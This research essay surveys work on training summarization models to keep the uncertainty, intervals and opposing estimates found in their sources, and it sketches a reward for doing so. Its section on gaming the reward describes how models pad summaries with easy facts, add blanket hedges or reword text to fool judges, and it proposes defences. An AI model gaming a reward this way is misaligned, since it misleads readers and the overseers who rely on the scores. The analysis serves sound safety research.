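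AI summaries often lose uncertainty. In *Possible or Definite?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 55% of the uncertain diagnostic statements when it summarized clinical texts. Of those it kept, it presented 42% as definite. A prompt designed to protect the uncertainty reduced that share to 25%. A detector that checks only whether a diagnosis appears in both texts would miss all of these changes from uncertain to definite.

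In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize conversations using a reward that can detect omissions. They first trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, then applied GRPO with a reward that combined similarity to a human-written summary, similarity in length, and a judge's score. The judge's score weights coverage of key information at 40%, understanding of what speakers imply at 30%, faithfulness at 20% and conciseness at 10%. The paper reports clear gains in faithfulness on a set of English chats, while similarity to the human summaries was about equal to that of strong earlier systems.

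If all the parts of this reward have the same scale, coverage makes up about 14% of the total and faithfulness 7%. The coverage and length parts both penalize very short summaries. But the criteria don't mention uncertainty, so whether the model learns to keep an interval depends on whether the judge counts it as key information. Rewarding reasonable inference could also backfire with research papers, where a model might infer a cause that the researchers only suggested.

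### Matching words to the model's own confidence

One line of research trains models to hedge, but the hedges express the model's own confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning for factual questions, such as who directed a film. A model answers each question ten times. Its confidence in an answer is the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. A fixed table turns that share into a phrase. For example, 40% to 55% becomes "possible", 55% to 70% becomes "likely", and anything above 90% becomes "certain". Another model can work the phrase into the answer, and the original model trains on the result.

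In this research, "faithful" means that the wording matches the model's confidence, not that a summary matches its source. The score for an answer is

1 − average over its claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

where *decisiveness* is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. A measure called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation) sorts answers into ten bands by confidence, averages the scores within each band, and then averages the bands. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the wording has nothing to do with the model's confidence.

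The training improved OLMo2 13B's cMFG from 0.52 to 0.78, while simply asking the model to express uncertainty achieved only 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions. It took only about 15 hours to create the data and 2.5 hours to train each model on one chip. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has the same goal but uses a reward instead of fixed examples.

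The method could remove the hedges it is supposed to add if it were applied unchanged to summaries. Suppose a model summarizes the job study ten times and reports job losses of 5.5% every time. The summaries don't contradict each other, so the model's confidence is 100%, and the wording from the table is "It is certain that job losses will be 5.5%." If the model misread a table in another paper in different ways, its summaries would disagree and it would learn to write "possible", even if the paper's finding was well established.

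The scoring method could still be useful if a researcher replaced the model's confidence with the certainty expressed in the source. Grouping findings by certainty would be especially valuable because hedged findings may be rare. Suppose 90% of findings have a certainty of 0.95 and 10% have 0.55, and a model states them all with a certainty of 0.95. A plain average across findings gives the model a near-perfect 0.96. Scoring each group separately and averaging the two scores gives 0.80, which makes the lost hedges much easier to see.

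The table of phrases is less likely to carry over. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) warns that radiologists differ widely in how they interpret hedging phrases. In a climate report, "low confidence" isn't a probability. Belem and colleagues compared the source and the summary directly, which avoids giving each phrase a number.

### The closest existing training runs

No published training run seems to reward a model for preserving the certainty, intervals or opposing estimates in the research it summarizes. The nearest examples come from medical imaging, where models write about a scan instead of summarizing a text.

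In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on phrases in which radiologists had hedged. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the factuality work.) But their reinforcement learning stage rewards format, clinical accuracy, coherent reasoning and attention to the right part of the image, with no separate term for hedging. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) rewards confidence scores that match the accuracy of the model's report, so it again targets the model's own reliability.

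*Look-Closer-Then-Diagnose* (2026) comes closer because it trains an ultrasound model to match an expert's uncertainty. The model is rewarded if its repeated answers agree when the sonographer was confident and vary when the sonographer was not. A summarizer could be trained to match a source's uncertainty in a similar way, but it would have to express the doubt in words, because someone who reads only one summary can't see how much repeated summaries would vary.

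The closest work on balance concerns opinions. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) cites research on *polarity calibration*, which aims to keep the mix of positive and negative views in a summary close to that in its sources. This could help with summaries of reviews, but research findings also differ in quality, so a summary of nine weak studies that find a benefit and one excellent study that finds harm should not be 90% positive.

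### How to build a reward for ranges

A developer could start with pairs that differ in only one feature. The examples below are illustrations, and nobody has trained a model on them.

| Feature | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Fast adoption may cost jobs" | "Fast adoption will cost jobs" |
| Bound | "Estimated losses are 5.5% (2 to 9)" | "Estimated losses are 5.5% (up to 9)" |
| Condition | "If adoption is fast, estimated losses are 5.5%" | "Over the next ten years, estimated losses are 5.5%" |
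| Opposing estimate | "Estimated losses are 5.5% and gains 3.5%" | "Estimated losses are 5.5%, or 11 jobs in 200" |
| Added hedge | "Smoking causes lung cancer" | "Smoking may cause lung cancer" |

The last pair matters because a model trained only on the others could learn to hedge everything. The two versions are also about the same length. If every rejected summary were shorter, the model might just learn to write more. Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem because the more factual answers tended to be shorter, so they used only pairs whose lengths differed by about 10% or less.

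Some evidence suggests that training on pairs of summaries works best when the two differ only slightly. In tests by Ye and colleagues, BART reached an AlignScore of 86.6 when the summaries in each pair were very similar and 72.0 when they were very different. Lakara and colleagues' smallest model reached a faithfulness score of 0.77 when the rejected summaries were lightly altered and 0.71 when they were heavily altered. Both results concern factual errors, so small changes to hedges might not work as well.

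For reinforcement learning, a possible reward is

reward = faithfulness + completeness − λ × certainty gap

The certainty gap is the average absolute difference in expressed certainty between each claim in the summary and the same claim in the source. λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the difference is absolute, the penalty applies to added hedges as well as lost ones. The completeness term would use a list of key facts, including the features in the retention checklist.

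This changes the result for the job study. Of its six key facts, the draft without an interval covers two (the central loss and the condition), so its reward is 1 + 2/6 = 1.33. With a correct interval, the draft covers three and earns 1.50. With a misprinted interval, it earns 0.50 + 2/6 = 0.83. If the model misprints the interval with probability e, its average reward for including one is

1.50 × (1 − e) + 0.83 × e

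This is higher than 1.33 as long as e is below 25%. The model now benefits from including an interval unless it gets more than a quarter of them wrong. A developer could move this limit by changing the weight on completeness. (All three drafts sound equally certain here, so the certainty gap doesn't affect the comparison.)

Other training runs suggest that rewarding completeness can work. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. When they also rewarded relevance and the number of correct facts, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and answers became 23% more detailed. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines checklist coverage with the accuracy of claims.

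A reward could also test whether a summary is useful. *RASPER* (2026) rewards summaries of clinical notes that help another model predict what happens to the patient, so leaving out an important fact can lower the reward. In the evaluation for *MaxIM* (2026), a judge compares summaries of papers partly by how much information they keep for answering later questions. If a question asked for the lower bound of an estimate, a summary without the interval would do worse. A prediction task is riskier because the predictor might do as well or better with a summary that overstates a diagnosis.

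*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, shows that the weight the reward gives to each error affects which errors the model makes. When the reward treated all errors as equally serious, descriptions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. Heavier penalties for severe errors lowered the false claims to 1.32 but raised the missing facts to 0.92. No setting in this test minimized both.

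### How a model could game the reward

A model could get full marks by copying the abstract, so the reward needs a length limit. Under that limit, the model might keep the key facts but make the summary unreadable, for instance by packing it with bare numbers. If the reward counted any correct fact, the model could pad its summary with easy ones. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about an immigration lawyer wrote one sentence about the lawyer and then a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A list of key facts fixed in advance would prevent this, but only if the list is good.

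Drawing up that list is hard to automate. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge found an average of 0.80 missing facts per description when it had a human-written description for comparison, and only 0.44 when it didn't. Two judges also agreed less about missing facts (a correlation of 0.33) than about false claims (0.54). People may therefore need to write or check the lists for at least some training documents.

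Rewards for hedging are also easy to game. A closing sentence such as "All these findings are uncertain" could satisfy a judge that scores the summary as a whole. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that hedging everything equally doesn't tell readers which claims to doubt. Comparing certainty claim by claim penalizes this blanket hedging.

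*ClaimDiff-RL* uses a simpler defence. It multiplies the reward by

e^(−c × excess vague phrases)

where c sets the strength of the penalty and the excess is the number of phrases such as "possibly" above an allowance that depends on length. That is reasonable for images, which usually settle what is in them. For research summaries the allowance should depend on the source, because a short summary of four uncertain findings may need four hedges. Even then, the count would miss a hedge that the model moved from a weak finding to a strong one.

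The judge may be the weakest part of the training setup. Kaliutau found that LLM judges often approve a changed hedge when the text around it changes too, so a model could learn to reword a passage heavily while making its claims firmer. Ordinary software can check whether the bounds in the summary match those in the source, and rewording doesn't affect an exact comparison of numbers. A reward for including opposing estimates is harder to protect, because the model could earn it by giving a poor outlying study as much space as ten good ones. A judge would need to assess the evidence to notice the false balance.

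A high reward at the end of training is weak evidence of success. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on one popular metric for radiology reports improved only that metric and produced very short reports. Anyone who trains a model to preserve ranges should test it with measures left out of the reward and have people compare some summaries with their sources.
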